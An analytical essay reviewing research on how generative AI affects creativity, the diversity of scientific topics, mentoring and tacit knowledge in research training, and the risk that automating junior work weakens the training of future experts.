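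The similarity among the ChatGPT users' ideas lasted longer than their advantage. Before the experiment, the average similarity between ideas was about the same in both groups, at 0.35 among the future ChatGPT users and 0.36 among the others. Thirty days after the experiment, with nobody using AI, the figures were 0.39 and 0.33. This suggests that ideas from an AI can shape people's thinking after they stop using it. But each student's ideas counted in many of the comparisons, so a few students with similar ideas could account for much of the gap. The paper is also inconsistent about novelty on day 30, since the text reports no difference but one table shows the former ChatGPT users ahead.

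De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs of lasting similarity in a few other studies, which they regard as preliminary.

*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people. The tasks included brainstorming, drafting emails and writing Facebook posts, according to the team's Harvard Business Review article, republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership. Some people used ChatGPT for one task and then did another alone, while others did both alone. AI improved the work people did with it, but the improvement did not carry over to the next task. As with the students, losing the advantage AI gave them does not mean people became less able to do the work themselves.

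People's feelings about the work did change. When they switched from working with AI to working alone, they felt more in control but also more bored and less interested in the work for its own sake. Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers blamed AI for making people feel disconnected from their tasks. Someone who finds unaided work boring may attempt less of it, even if they are as capable as ever. A change in mood after a single switch doesn't show whether this happens over months.

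None of the experiments covered here followed people through years of AI use. *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* (Gupta and Shabista, 2026) outlines ways to test whether sustained use causes "creative atrophy", which remains a hypothesis. Surveys cannot settle the question. In *GenAI dependence and graduate students’ research creativity*, students who depended more on AI tended to work better with it and to be more creative, but this may only mean that creative students make better use of AI.

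### Brainstorming and carrying out the idea

AI's effect on creative work also depends on which part of the work people give it. In a 2025 study by Hou and colleagues, which Yao summarises, using AI for brainstorming made both novices' and experts' designs more creative, but using it to carry out the design helped only novices. Experts took longer and their designs were no more creative, perhaps because describing exactly what they wanted took more time than making it themselves.

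Yao also cites Chen and Chan's study of advertising. Experts produced worse advertisements when an AI wrote the first draft, while non-experts produced better ones when the AI commented on their own drafts.

*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns managers that leaving people passive in the early creative stages can reduce their satisfaction and the quality of their work. It recommends keeping people substantially involved, or prompting AI systems differently, to preserve variety. This need not conflict with the result on brainstorming, because a designer who brainstorms with an AI is still choosing and developing ideas rather than waiting for the AI's idea. Hou and colleagues' finding concerns the creativity of each person's design, so the designs could still have become more alike. The finding also does not show what the designers could do later without AI.

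### A narrower range of topics in science

The largest study of variety in research found a similar split between individuals and the group. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) analyzed 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as other scientists and received almost five times as many citations. But the papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics.

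To measure this range, the researchers used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then drew samples of papers, found the average position of each sample, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper:

knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖,

where pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average position. If four papers lay along a line at 1, 2, 3 and 10, their average would be 4 and their knowledge extent would be 6. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for those that did not. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of their subfields.

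This measure depends heavily on the single farthest paper, but AI papers also clustered more on a measure that accounts for the spread of all the papers. A more serious concern is that papers using AI often mention the same methods, such as neural networks, in their abstracts, which could make their topics look closer together than they are.

The 4.63% is also a difference between papers that used AI and papers that did not. It doesn't show that science as a whole has shrunk by that amount, since only 0.75% of the papers used AI. The study is weak evidence about the effects of chatbots, because it covers research back to 1980 and most of the common methods in it were older forms of machine learning.

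Even if the narrowing is real, scientists need not have become less imaginative. Hao and colleagues found that a topic's popularity, impact and priority for funders had almost nothing to do with where scientists adopted AI. The amount of available data seemed to matter much more. Machine learning needs many examples, so a biologist who wants to use it has good reason to study proteins with thousands of known structures instead of the origin of life, which left little data.

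Career incentives could strengthen this pull. If AI papers bring more citations and earlier promotion, ambitious scientists will tend to choose questions that AI can help with. The study cannot fully establish that AI caused these career advantages, because scientists who adopt it may already differ from those who do not. But scientists who merely believe that AI will help their careers have the same reason to choose topics with plentiful data.

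The study is therefore better evidence of a change in what scientists attempt than of a loss of ability. Published papers show the questions scientists pursued, but not the ones they thought of and dropped. To test for weaker imagination, researchers could ask scientists to propose questions without AI, as if data and funding were no obstacle, and repeat the exercise over several years. If imagination had weakened, those who relied most on AI should eventually propose a narrower range of questions than similar colleagues who used it little.

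## How do scientists learn to generate and direct ideas?

Few scientists take a course in choosing research questions. Most learn by working beside someone more experienced, first as doctoral students and often then as postdocs, in temporary research jobs after the doctorate. In those years they do a lot of routine work, such as coding, cleaning data and running tests on samples, and spend time with people who have good ideas. Scientists who delegate much of the routine work to AI could still develop judgement if it comes mainly from those people and they stay in contact with them. If judgement comes mainly from the routine work, delegating that work puts it at risk.

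### A laser that nobody could build from a paper

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued that people know more than they can tell. For example, someone can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. He thought much scientific skill was tacit in this way, and that apprentices had to learn it from a master's example.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed scientists who were trying to copy a new carbon dioxide laser. The journals described the design well, but Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that nobody could make the laser work unless they had spent time in a laboratory that already had a working one.

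One obstacle was the length of a wire. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor, which stores electric charge, connected to the laser's top electrode. People who had only the diagram naturally put this heavy part on the bench, so the wire was long. A long wire has high inductance, so it resists sudden changes in current, but the laser needed a sudden burst of current. People who had visited a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

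Nobody built a working laser by learning from a go-between who had never built one, and some people who learned from a successful builder still failed. Learners could not tell whether they had picked up what they needed until they tried their own laser.

Some tacit knowledge is only knowledge that nobody has written down yet. Once somebody had noticed that the wire mattered, they could have put its length in a manual. The study is also about getting equipment to work. It is good evidence that people learn technique through contact with each other, but it does not show that they learn to have ideas that way.

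Judging ideas is harder to learn because the feedback is so poor. Scientists could tell that a laser of this kind worked because it could make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins also studied early detectors of gravitational waves, ripples in space and time, and there the scientists could not agree on whether a working detector should detect anything. Choosing a research question is more like building one of those detectors. A book passage on "scientific taste", reprinted in The Marginalian (2012), describes taste as a feeling that a line of work is worth following, perhaps without knowing why, and adds that only the results show how reliable the feeling is. Those results can take years, so a beginner who learned only from their own choices would get very few lessons. An adviser can pass on the lessons of a whole career, including mistaken lessons.

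Scientists say that apprentices learn which questions are worth asking, which data look wrong and when to stop. Suppose a student's graph rises and then levels off at exactly 4,095. An adviser may recognise this as the largest number a 12-bit instrument can record and conclude that the detector has reached its limit, where the student might have reported a discovery. Apprentices also have to learn when to keep trying. One physicist said that aligning a helium-neon laser takes so much patience that people who had not been told it could work would never believe it.

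These are plausible accounts of what apprentices learn, but they rest mostly on scientists' memories. The large studies of mentoring measure careers instead.

### Laureates who trained laureates

For *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman studied Americans who won Nobel prizes between 1907 and 1972, and interviewed 41 of the 56 laureates then living in the United States. Of 92 laureates, 48 had worked as students or assistants under someone who also won the prize. Ten of these mentors had together trained 30 American laureates.

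Zuckerman's evidence suggests at least four reasons for this pattern:

- **Selection:** eminent scientists looked for the most talented students, and ambitious students looked for the leaders in their fields. More than half the laureates had fathers who were scientists, science teachers, engineers or physicians, which probably helped them to know where to apply.
- **Sponsorship:** masters nominated their former students for the prize and often lobbied hard for them.
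- **Resources:** students who did well early got better access to equipment, money and research opportunities.
- **Know-how:** masters helped students to recognise important problems and encouraged them to take on risky ones.

Only the last is learning. A list of winners is not enough to distinguish it from the others, because the list leaves out equally talented students who trained under less famous scientists.

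### Students taught before the prize

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to make the missing comparison. They linked academic family trees to the publications of 37,157 mentors and students, who wrote 1,167,518 papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017.

The researchers grouped mentors who were alike on 11 measures, including field, citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a major scientific prize. The researchers followed the students who had graduated before that prize. Mentors with similar reputations should attract similar students, and these students could not have chosen a mentor for a prize the mentor had not yet won. The future prizewinners' students and the other mentors' students did get first jobs at universities of similar rank, and a sample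 of them had similar IQ scores.

| Honour the student later received | How much likelier with a future prizewinner as mentor | After statistical adjustment | Plausible range after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific prize | 5.2 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Election to the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Both of these, and citations in the top quarter of the field | 5.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.0 to 2.3 |

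The paper's summary reports a two- to fourfold rise, but the adjusted figures are at or below the bottom of that range. They may be too low, because the adjustment controls for the students' own citations, which good training could have increased.

For about ten years after graduating, students of future prizewinners received fewer citations than the other students (an average of 28 a year compared with 37). After that, they received more. Brian Uzzi suggests in Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020) that controversial work takes longer to win recognition than safe work.

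Sponsorship could produce the same delay. Ma and colleagues found similar results for students who had left at least ten years before the mentor's prize, and argue that these students had built their own reputations by then. But scientists usually need nominations to win honours, and a former adviser who has just won a major prize is well placed to nominate them.

It is also uncertain when the mentors acquired their special ability. *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024) found that future prizewinners were already more innovative than scientists with similar records, but describes the gap as growing in the four to five years before the prize. Students who left ten years before the prize might have missed the mentor's most innovative period.

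The most successful students worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. Ma and colleagues infer from this that students learn versatile skills, such as selecting a problem and framing a question, and do best when they apply those skills to something new. The pattern is more consistent with mentors teaching judgement than with students simply inheriting a fashionable topic.

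The result for shared papers is weaker than it looks, because successful scientists tend to write more papers with other people, which lowers the share written with their adviser. Suppose two students each write four papers with their adviser. One then leaves research, so the share is 100%. The other writes 96 more papers with other people, so the share is 4%. The second student is far more likely to win a prize, but the lower share need not be the reason.

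### Graduate and postdoctoral mentors

A scientist can learn different things from a doctoral adviser and a postdoctoral one. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues studied 18,856 scientists who had both, mostly in neuroscience, in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (2018). They counted scientists as continuing in academic research if they later trained at least one student or postdoc, which about 40% did.

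The postdoctoral mentor's record was a better predictor of whether a trainee continued than the doctoral adviser's. The odds of continuing rose by 8.9% for each extra person that mentor trained per decade, so five extra people per decade would raise a 40% chance to about 51%.

The researchers also estimated how similar people's work was by comparing the wording of their abstracts, leaving out papers they had written together. Trainees did best when their two mentors worked on different subjects and the trainees' own papers resembled the work of both. Liénard and colleagues conclude that combining two mentors' expertise helps a career. That may be because it produces better ideas, but trainees whose mentors work on different subjects also know more potential employers.

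The team found that neither moving to a more prolific mentor after the doctorate nor moving into a busier subfield explained the importance of postdoctoral mentors. They could not rule out selection. Postdoctoral mentors can judge talent better than doctoral advisers can, because they choose people who have already done several years of research.

Results from other fields are less consistent. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, followed more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Having several doctoral supervisors helped, but scientists whose supervisors had different expertise were more likely either to train many students later or to train none. Malmgren and colleagues (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, found that mathematicians whose advisers had trained few students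 went on to train 37% more students than expected, whereas in the life sciences prolific mentors produced prolific trainees. The number of people a scientist trains depends on jobs and funding as well as ability, so it is a crude measure of whether the scientist learned to have good ideas.

### When the professors were expelled

Universities cannot reasonably assign students to mentors at random, as an experiment would require. The nearest substitute is the Nazi purge of German universities. In April 1933 the government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. German universities dismissed about 18% of their mathematics professors within two years. Göttingen lost 10 of 17, and David Hilbert, its most famous mathematician, told the education minister that there was really no mathematics left there.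 Berlin lost 5 of 13, while many other departments lost nobody.

In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used these dismissals to study 690 people who earned mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He scored each professor by the citations to their papers from the years before the dismissals, and measured a department's quality by its professors' average score. A department whose professors scored 1, 2 and 3 had a quality of 2, which would fall to 1.5 if it lost the strongest and rise to 2.5 if it lost the weakest. He then compared the change in students' careers at departments that lost strong professors with the change elsewhere, so lasting differences between departments could not explain the result.

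An increase of one standard deviation in a department's quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points (the average was 24%) and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points (the average was 19%). It also added about six citations over a lifetime (the average was 11).

This is much stronger causal evidence than the matched mentors provide, because the Nazis did not dismiss professors based on their students' talent. The results also held when Waldinger left out Jewish students, whom the government was also persecuting.

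The dismissals still changed several things at once. Some students must have lost a supervisor partway through a dissertation. Most of the expelled professors emigrated, so they could no longer easily teach their students, and they had also lost their influence over German appointments. Becoming a professor may depend on that influence, but publishing a good dissertation and being cited decades later probably depend on it less.

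### Is it teaching, or talent and connections?

Waldinger's results make it unlikely that selection explains everything. They are also evidence against equipment as the main explanation, at least in mathematics, which needs little equipment. The remaining explanations are know-how and sponsorship, and both seem to matter.

*The Scientific Prize Network Predicts Who Pushes the Boundaries of Science* (2018) found that a scientist's academic family tree matters most for becoming a prizewinner, while co-authors become more important later. Invention shows a similar pattern. In *Faculty as catalysts for training new inventors*, Delgado and Murray report that 4% of doctoral students in science and engineering at leading American universities filed a first patent during their training, compared with 23% of those whose advisers were prolific inventors. These students filed jointly with their advisers,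 so they may have learned how to invent or simply joined a project that was about to produce a patent.

Ma and colleagues did not measure know-how in the matched-mentor study, and they call for research that does. Roberta Sinatra, who studies social systems with large data sets, went further than the data when she told Chemistry World that the study shows that "hidden know-how" passes from mentor to student. She based this on how carefully the study controlled for other explanations.

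Their matching may also have missed a small difference in talent, which is enough to matter for rare honours. Suppose scientific achievement follows a bell curve and the top 1% win prizes. If one group's average were 0.3 standard deviations higher, about 2.1% of that group would win, roughly twice the rate. First jobs and a sample of IQ scores may not reveal such a gap. By the same arithmetic, a mentor who doubles a student's chance of a prize need not have made the student a much better scientist.

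Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that established professors did not become less productive when their departments lost good colleagues, although they depended heavily on good co-authors. Doctoral students, however, suffered from the loss of local staff. They were still acquiring the training and outside network that professors already had.

Good mentors therefore probably improve their students' careers, and part of the benefit probably comes from what the students learn, though nobody has established how much.

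### Lab meetings, teaching and postdocs

Career records cannot show what happens inside a laboratory. Education researchers have looked more closely by scoring what students write.

In *Graduate Students' Teaching Experiences Improve Their Methodological Research Skills*, Feldon, Peugh and colleagues (2011) asked 95 graduate students to write a research proposal in autumn and revise it by late spring. Forty-six of the students did only research, and the other 49 also taught undergraduates or schoolchildren. At least two specialists scored each proposal on ten skills.

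Students who also taught improved more at two of the ten skills, writing testable hypotheses and designing experiments. The advantages were about 0.40 and 0.48 standard deviations, though the paper's charts show 0.58 and 0.63. The students were not randomly assigned to teach, and adjusting for earlier research experience, reasoning ability and first proposals may not have removed every difference between the groups. But better writing in general cannot explain the result, because the students who taught had no such advantage in the other eight skills.

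Feldon's team offers an explanation that applies directly to routine work. A new research assistant often joins a project after someone else has chosen the question, designed the experiments and won the grant. The assistant may spend a year on one or two similar problems without making any of those decisions. A teacher has to help students with many different problems and explain the reasoning aloud. This variety resembles comparing several cases, which has been found to make people more likely to apply a principle to a new problem.

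A larger study by Feldon, Litson and colleagues, *Postdocs’ Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students’ Skill Development*, recruited 336 doctoral students in biology at 53 American universities. Each year for four years, the students submitted a piece of scientific writing they had produced alone, and two reviewers scored it on 12 skills, from framing hypotheses to spotting alternative explanations. The students also reported who in their laboratory took part in which activities.

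The odds that a student improved steadily over the four years were 4.2 times as high in laboratories where postdocs joined in discussions. That would raise a 25% chance to about 58%. Postdocs who didn't take part made no detectable difference. Discussions with senior doctoral students also predicted progress in the later years, but nothing the advisers did predicted it.

That last result does not mean that advisers are useless, because if nearly all of them join discussions, a survey has very few who don't to compare them with. Advisers also choose the postdocs and decide how the laboratory runs, and a well-run laboratory may have both livelier discussions and better students. The estimate for postdocs is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 11.1. The researchers tested 78 possible predictors, and by the fourth year up to 57% of the writing scores were missing.

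Other evidence also suggests that much of the teaching comes from people only a few years ahead of the student. In *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities in the United Kingdom and the United States*, 26 of 32 students said they had learned their laboratory techniques mainly from postdocs or senior students. In the larger study, students said postdocs gave them hands-on instruction and feedback, and showed them what an academic career looks like. Collins later argued that some tacit knowledge belongs to a community more than to any one person, according to Taber's (2013) review of his book on the subject. If so, students need to learn from the group as well as from a brilliant adviser.

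### Does routine work produce good ideas?

There is almost no direct evidence that coding, cleaning data or running tests makes scientists better at generating ideas. None of these studies measured how much routine work each student did and then compared the quality of their ideas. Students who do the most routine work also tend to spend the most time in the laboratory, so the effects of practice are hard to separate from the effects of contact with other people there.

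The limited evidence suggests that doing research is not enough to learn how to generate and direct ideas. About half of the biology students' skills stayed flat or declined slightly over four years of training, though the missing scores make that figure uncertain. The students who only did research improved less at generating hypotheses and designing experiments than those who also taught. After 1933, German mathematics students could still practise as much as they liked, but they did worse without strong professors.

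But contact without practice may not be enough either. The people who copied the laser had to build one as well as visit one. In *A novel undergraduate biomedical laboratory course concept*, students who worked on real research said they learned more than in ordinary practical classes, because when something went wrong they had to find a solution instead of looking at a neighbour's result. This is only their impression, and it concerns solving problems more than choosing them. Still, it suggests that the useful part of routine work is dealing with what goes wrong.

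Practice could also help students learn more from contact with experienced researchers. A student who has spent a week on a puzzling result has something to ask at the laboratory meeting, and will probably understand the answer better. The postdocs who answer learned to do research partly through such work. Nobody seems to have tested how much either effect matters, though both affect what happens when AI takes over junior research work, and whether research leaders can manage without having done that work.

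The student whose graph levelled off at 4,095 learned about the detector's limit because the adviser saw the graph and explained the cause. If an AI had removed those readings while cleaning the data, the analysis might have been better, but the student and adviser would have had no reason to discuss the readings unless the AI had pointed them out.

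## What happens to training when AI does the junior work?

Experts usually take on trainees because they have work they can't do alone. Surgeons came to need trainees' help much less when hospitals bought surgical robots, before language models existed.

In *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane compared how trainees learned surgery with and without robots. He observed surgery at five sites over two years and ran an interview study covering 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In open surgery, the surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so a trainee starts by holding tissue out of the way and stitching, then takes on more of the operation as their skill grows. With a robot, the surgeon controls the instruments alone from a console, so trainees spent most of their time watching.

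A minority of trainees still became competent through unofficial routes. They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of broader training. They rehearsed away from patients, for example on simulators. They also operated near the limit of their ability with less supervision than hospital policy called for. Hospitals did not forbid or punish these practices, but they produced narrow specialists, and fewer experts than hospitals needed.

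The surgical robots still needed an expert to control them, but they let that expert do work that used to take two people. AI could have a similar effect on research if a professor can use it to get an analysis in an afternoon that would take a student months.

### Who bears the cost of lost training

An employer that stops giving work to juniors saves money immediately, but much of the harm may fall on other people years later. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025; revised 2026) models this problem.

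In the revised model, everyone is a novice for one period and an expert for the next. Novices do routine tasks for an expert and learn by working alongside them. For simplicity, Ide assumes that novices become exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for.

Much of what novices learn is tacit, which makes it hard to buy and sell. Courts can't check whether an expert has passed on good judgement, and banks can't repossess it from a borrower who stops paying. Novices without savings therefore exchange their work for training by accepting low wages or very long hours, but they can't offer more than free labour.

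This limit can lead experts to automate too much. Suppose an unpaid year with a leading expert is worth $200,000 to a junior in later earnings, while the junior's next-best job is worth $120,000, counting its pay and what it teaches. The junior's work is worth $50,000 to the expert, and a machine's work would be worth $70,000 after costs. The expert gains $20,000 by using the machine, and the junior loses $80,000. Both would be better off if the junior paid the expert $30,000 to keep the place, but the junior doesn't have the money and can't borrow it.

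In Ide's model, juniors who lose places with the best experts still find jobs, but with less skilled experts. Suppose there are ten juniors and ten experts, with skills from 1 to 10. If each expert needs two juniors, the best five experts train everyone, and the juniors' average skill will be 8. If automation cuts the need to 1.25 juniors each, the best eight experts train them, and the average will be 6.5. The number of junior jobs has not changed, but the next generation of experts is less skilled and will pass on less skill.

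Ide compares output after a new round of automation with what it would have been otherwise. After *t* periods, the ratio is

(m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/n)^(−(1−θ)) × (1 − Δ/n)^(θt),

where n is the number of juniors each expert needed before, Δ is how many of those places the machines take, m/h is how productive a machine is compared with a junior, and θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. The first term is the gain from machines doing the tasks better. The second is the gain from freeing juniors to help experts who previously had none. The third is the loss from weaker training, which grows every period.

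To illustrate the model, Ide uses n = 1.7, Δ = 0.5, m/h = 2 and θ = 0.5. These are example values, not estimates of the real economy. They give:

| Periods after automation | Output compared with no new automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | About the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

Automation therefore raises output at first but permanently slows its growth, so output eventually falls below the level it would have reached otherwise. Ide shows that the automation lowers total welfare if the weight people give to future income is above a certain threshold, and raises it otherwise.

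The size of the effect depends a lot on the assumptions. In the table's example, automation takes about 29% of junior work. If a period lasts ten years, as Ide's discount rate suggests, annual growth falls from about 2.7% to 0.9%. The 2025 version of the model assumed, among other changes, that new ideas drive growth as well as training. In that version, automating 30% of entry-level tasks lowered annual growth by only about 0.35 percentage points, from 2%, and automating 5% lowered it by about 0.05 points. Even so, the slowdown cancelled the initial gain within 20 years in both cases. Ide describes these figures as rough calculations rather than forecasts, and they leave out any new ideas that AI might produce.

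The model's central assumption, that juniors learn more from better experts, has some support. German mathematics students did worse after the Nazis expelled their professors. Ide also cites a study of a Fortune 500 company that found young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Another study found that economists who entered a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and remained less productive in research for years. But no study has yet shown that AI moves juniors from better mentors to worse ones.

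Research also differs from Ide's model because governments and charities pay for many doctoral places partly to train people, so a professor with a funded student does not need to recover the cost from the student's work. The problem returns when a professor can spend a grant on either a student or AI. The professor gets the extra papers, but much of the benefit of training a student would go to the student and later employers.

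### Learning that other people depend on

Juniors may also choose to learn less. People who work out a problem themselves often produce knowledge that others can use, but they have no reason to consider that benefit when deciding whether to make the effort. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when AI makes that effort less worthwhile.

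In this model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as how different investments work. Specific knowledge concerns one person's situation, such as how much risk an investor can afford. People acquire both through the same effort, and some of the general knowledge they produce spreads to others. An AI agent that gives good personal advice removes much of people's reason to make that effort.

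Suppose a programmer could spend an hour, at a cost of $50 in lost time, working out why a program fails. Fixing the program is worth $60 to the programmer, and posting the explanation online is worth $40 to other people. If AI can fix the program, working out the fault might be worth only $20 to the programmer, who will no longer do it. But with the $40 to other people, the work would still be worth $60, more than it costs. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell as people turned to AI for answers.

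The loss can compound, because people with less general knowledge get less from their own efforts. In the model, this can end in "knowledge collapse", in which people's general knowledge eventually disappears even though AI still gives them good personal advice. A collapse can happen when the AI's advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply as learning becomes less worthwhile. More accurate AI makes people better off up to a point, beyond which it can make them worse off. Better ways of sharing what people have learned always help.

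The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, summarises the policy that follows from the model as a temporary moratorium on AI agents while public knowledge recovers, then a permanent cap on their accuracy. That would be a drastic response to a theoretical model. It would deliberately give people worse advice, perhaps about their health, and nobody has measured how close any real field is to collapse.

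Robbins's reply, *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike and lives for only one period. Real communities include older experts who pass on knowledge for the sake of their apprentices or their reputation, even if AI has made learning less rewarding for the young. Even a few of them would keep general knowledge from falling to zero. This is a good objection to the prediction of total collapse, but those experts eventually retire. Unless younger people have learned enough to replace them, the experts only delay the loss, and Ide's problem of who trains the next generation remains.

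AI can also add to general knowledge. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) note in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that AI systems now generate hypotheses, run analyses and write papers. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce some knowledge without human effort in their model, the stock of knowledge no longer fell to zero, though relying on AI could still reduce it. Total collapse therefore seems unlikely in science. More plausibly, AI will keep producing results while fewer people understand them.

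### When losing a skill is worth it

Keeping a skill takes practice, and some skills are no longer worth the time. If AI does a task reliably and will always be available, people who stop practising it can spend that time on something harder. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that science loses skills all the time. Few researchers could calculate by hand what their statistical software calculates, and few physicists can derive all the results their instruments rely on.

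Ide's analysis includes several cases in which automation does no harm to training, or even helps it:

- **The task teaches nothing.** If a junior learns nothing from reformatting references, automating that work saves time at no cost to training.
- **Experts take on more projects.** Suppose an expert runs one project with two juniors. If AI halves the juniors needed per project and frees enough time for the expert to run three projects, the expert will train three juniors instead of two.
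- **New junior work appears.** Spreadsheets did the arithmetic that clerks used to do, but they also created work for junior analysts, such as checking complicated formulas.
- **Each junior gets more attention.** An expert with fewer juniors may teach each of them better.

Experts will not always have time for more projects. If an expert spends most of their time supervising the remaining juniors, or if the machine is only slightly better than a junior, automating other tasks frees very little of the expert's time.

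Researchers may also use the time AI saves to produce more instead of learning. In *The Human Guarantee*, an open letter, 36 mostly early-career geoscientists (Zaccagnino, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) write that automating routine work could create time for mentoring and more demanding research. But they warn that universities may come to expect more papers, and that researchers who use AI carelessly to publish faster could pressure everyone else to do the same.

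Losing a skill is therefore efficient only if the AI is reliable and remains available, the task is not an important way of learning something else that people still need, and people make good use of the time they save. Long division probably meets these conditions for most scientists, but debugging an analysis may not, because it teaches habits that people also use to check results.

Heidari and Mohseni want the scientific community as a whole to remain able to explain and challenge its results, and to pass that ability on. This doesn't require everyone to keep every skill, and for some skills a few specialists may be enough. But each laboratory would rather have another one pay to train those specialists, so a field could lose a skill that most of its members wanted to preserve.

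Heidari and Mohseni would want people to keep these abilities even if AI were better than people at every core task in science, because they see human understanding as one of the aims of science. They accept that money spent on explaining a treatment that works can't be spent on finding another. Someone who values science only for its results could reasonably reject that trade-off, as long as the AI's results were reliable.

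### Are junior jobs disappearing?

Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It uses American records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do or help with.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations. In the other three-fifths, it grew by about 10%. If it had grown by 10% in the exposed occupations too, it would have reached 1.10 times its starting level instead of 0.89 times. Employment there was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace:

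1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%.

The same measure was 15% in July 2025. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment fell mostly in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mainly use it to support their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say these figures do not prove that AI caused the gap. Some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology companies and when they account for interest rates and remote work.

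Hiring has changed in some European countries too. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for France's central bank by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were also ending, and companies that used AI intensively employed about as many people in total as other companies. According to Gizmodo, an Irish government report also found that the changes had come mainly through hiring rather than existing workers losing their jobs.

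Studies that compare companies bear more directly on the decision to replace juniors. Ide cites Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that companies adopting generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to companies that did not, while senior employment was unaffected. But the companies that adopted AI may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway. Ide also cites a Danish study that found little effect on earnings despite widespread use of chatbots, and a Brazilian one in which AI seemed to displace young people in administrative jobs but help those in production.

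Fewer junior jobs do not necessarily mean fewer experts later. Suppose a law firm used to hire 100 juniors and eventually promote 20 of them to partner. If it hires 81, it can still promote 20 by raising the promotion rate from 20% to about 25%. The new partners might be slightly less able, or they might be just as good if the firm had been hiring more juniors than it needed. People who miss out on one job may also train elsewhere or start a few years later.

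The number of experts could also fall if juniors keep their jobs but let AI do the work they would have learned from. The trial of patent lawyers included too few juniors to show whether this happens. In Ide's model, every junior has a job, but expertise still suffers because some juniors work for weaker experts. Ide mentions press reports of graduates going to smaller, less prestigious companies, but the employment studies do not track where individual juniors end up.

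Any shortage would also take time to appear. Someone who couldn't get a first job in 2024 might otherwise have become a senior specialist around 2034. Once employers notice the shortage, they may need another ten years to train more specialists.

### What doctoral students would hand over

Doctoral students have more say than most juniors over which parts of their work they give to AI. Angelini and Lyrvall (2026), in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, analysed a survey by the journal *Nature* of 3,785 doctoral students in science, technology, mathematics and medicine. It asked how comfortable they were using AI for five research tasks. The students fell into four groups:

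| Group | Share | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | 44% | Fairly comfortable using AI to find and summarise papers, much less so for writing, analysing data or designing experiments |
| Status quo | 34% | Uncomfortable with all five uses, but less so for finding and summarising papers |
| All-purpose | 16% | Comfortable with all five uses |
| Undecided | 7% | Often answered "don't know" |

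Most students were reluctant to hand over the tasks closest to their own intellectual contribution. That is mildly reassuring, but the students volunteered for the survey, which asked what they were comfortable with rather than what they did. More than half used AI for their research at least weekly. The survey also took place in May and June 2025, when AI tools were much less capable than they are now.

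Students' comfort with giving a task to AI also does not show how much they would learn by doing it themselves. Many students were happy to have AI summarise papers, but a student who reads the originals may notice weak methods or odd results that a summary leaves out. A student who refuses to let AI tidy a table may learn nothing from doing it by hand.

### How should research training change?

One proposal is that trainees first do skill-building work without AI, then use AI once they can judge its output. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz proposes this for first-year law students. Heidari and Mohseni's requirement that each generation keep the ability to explain and challenge results also supports this approach. For example, a doctoral student might write and debug a first analysis without AI, then let AI do similar ones.

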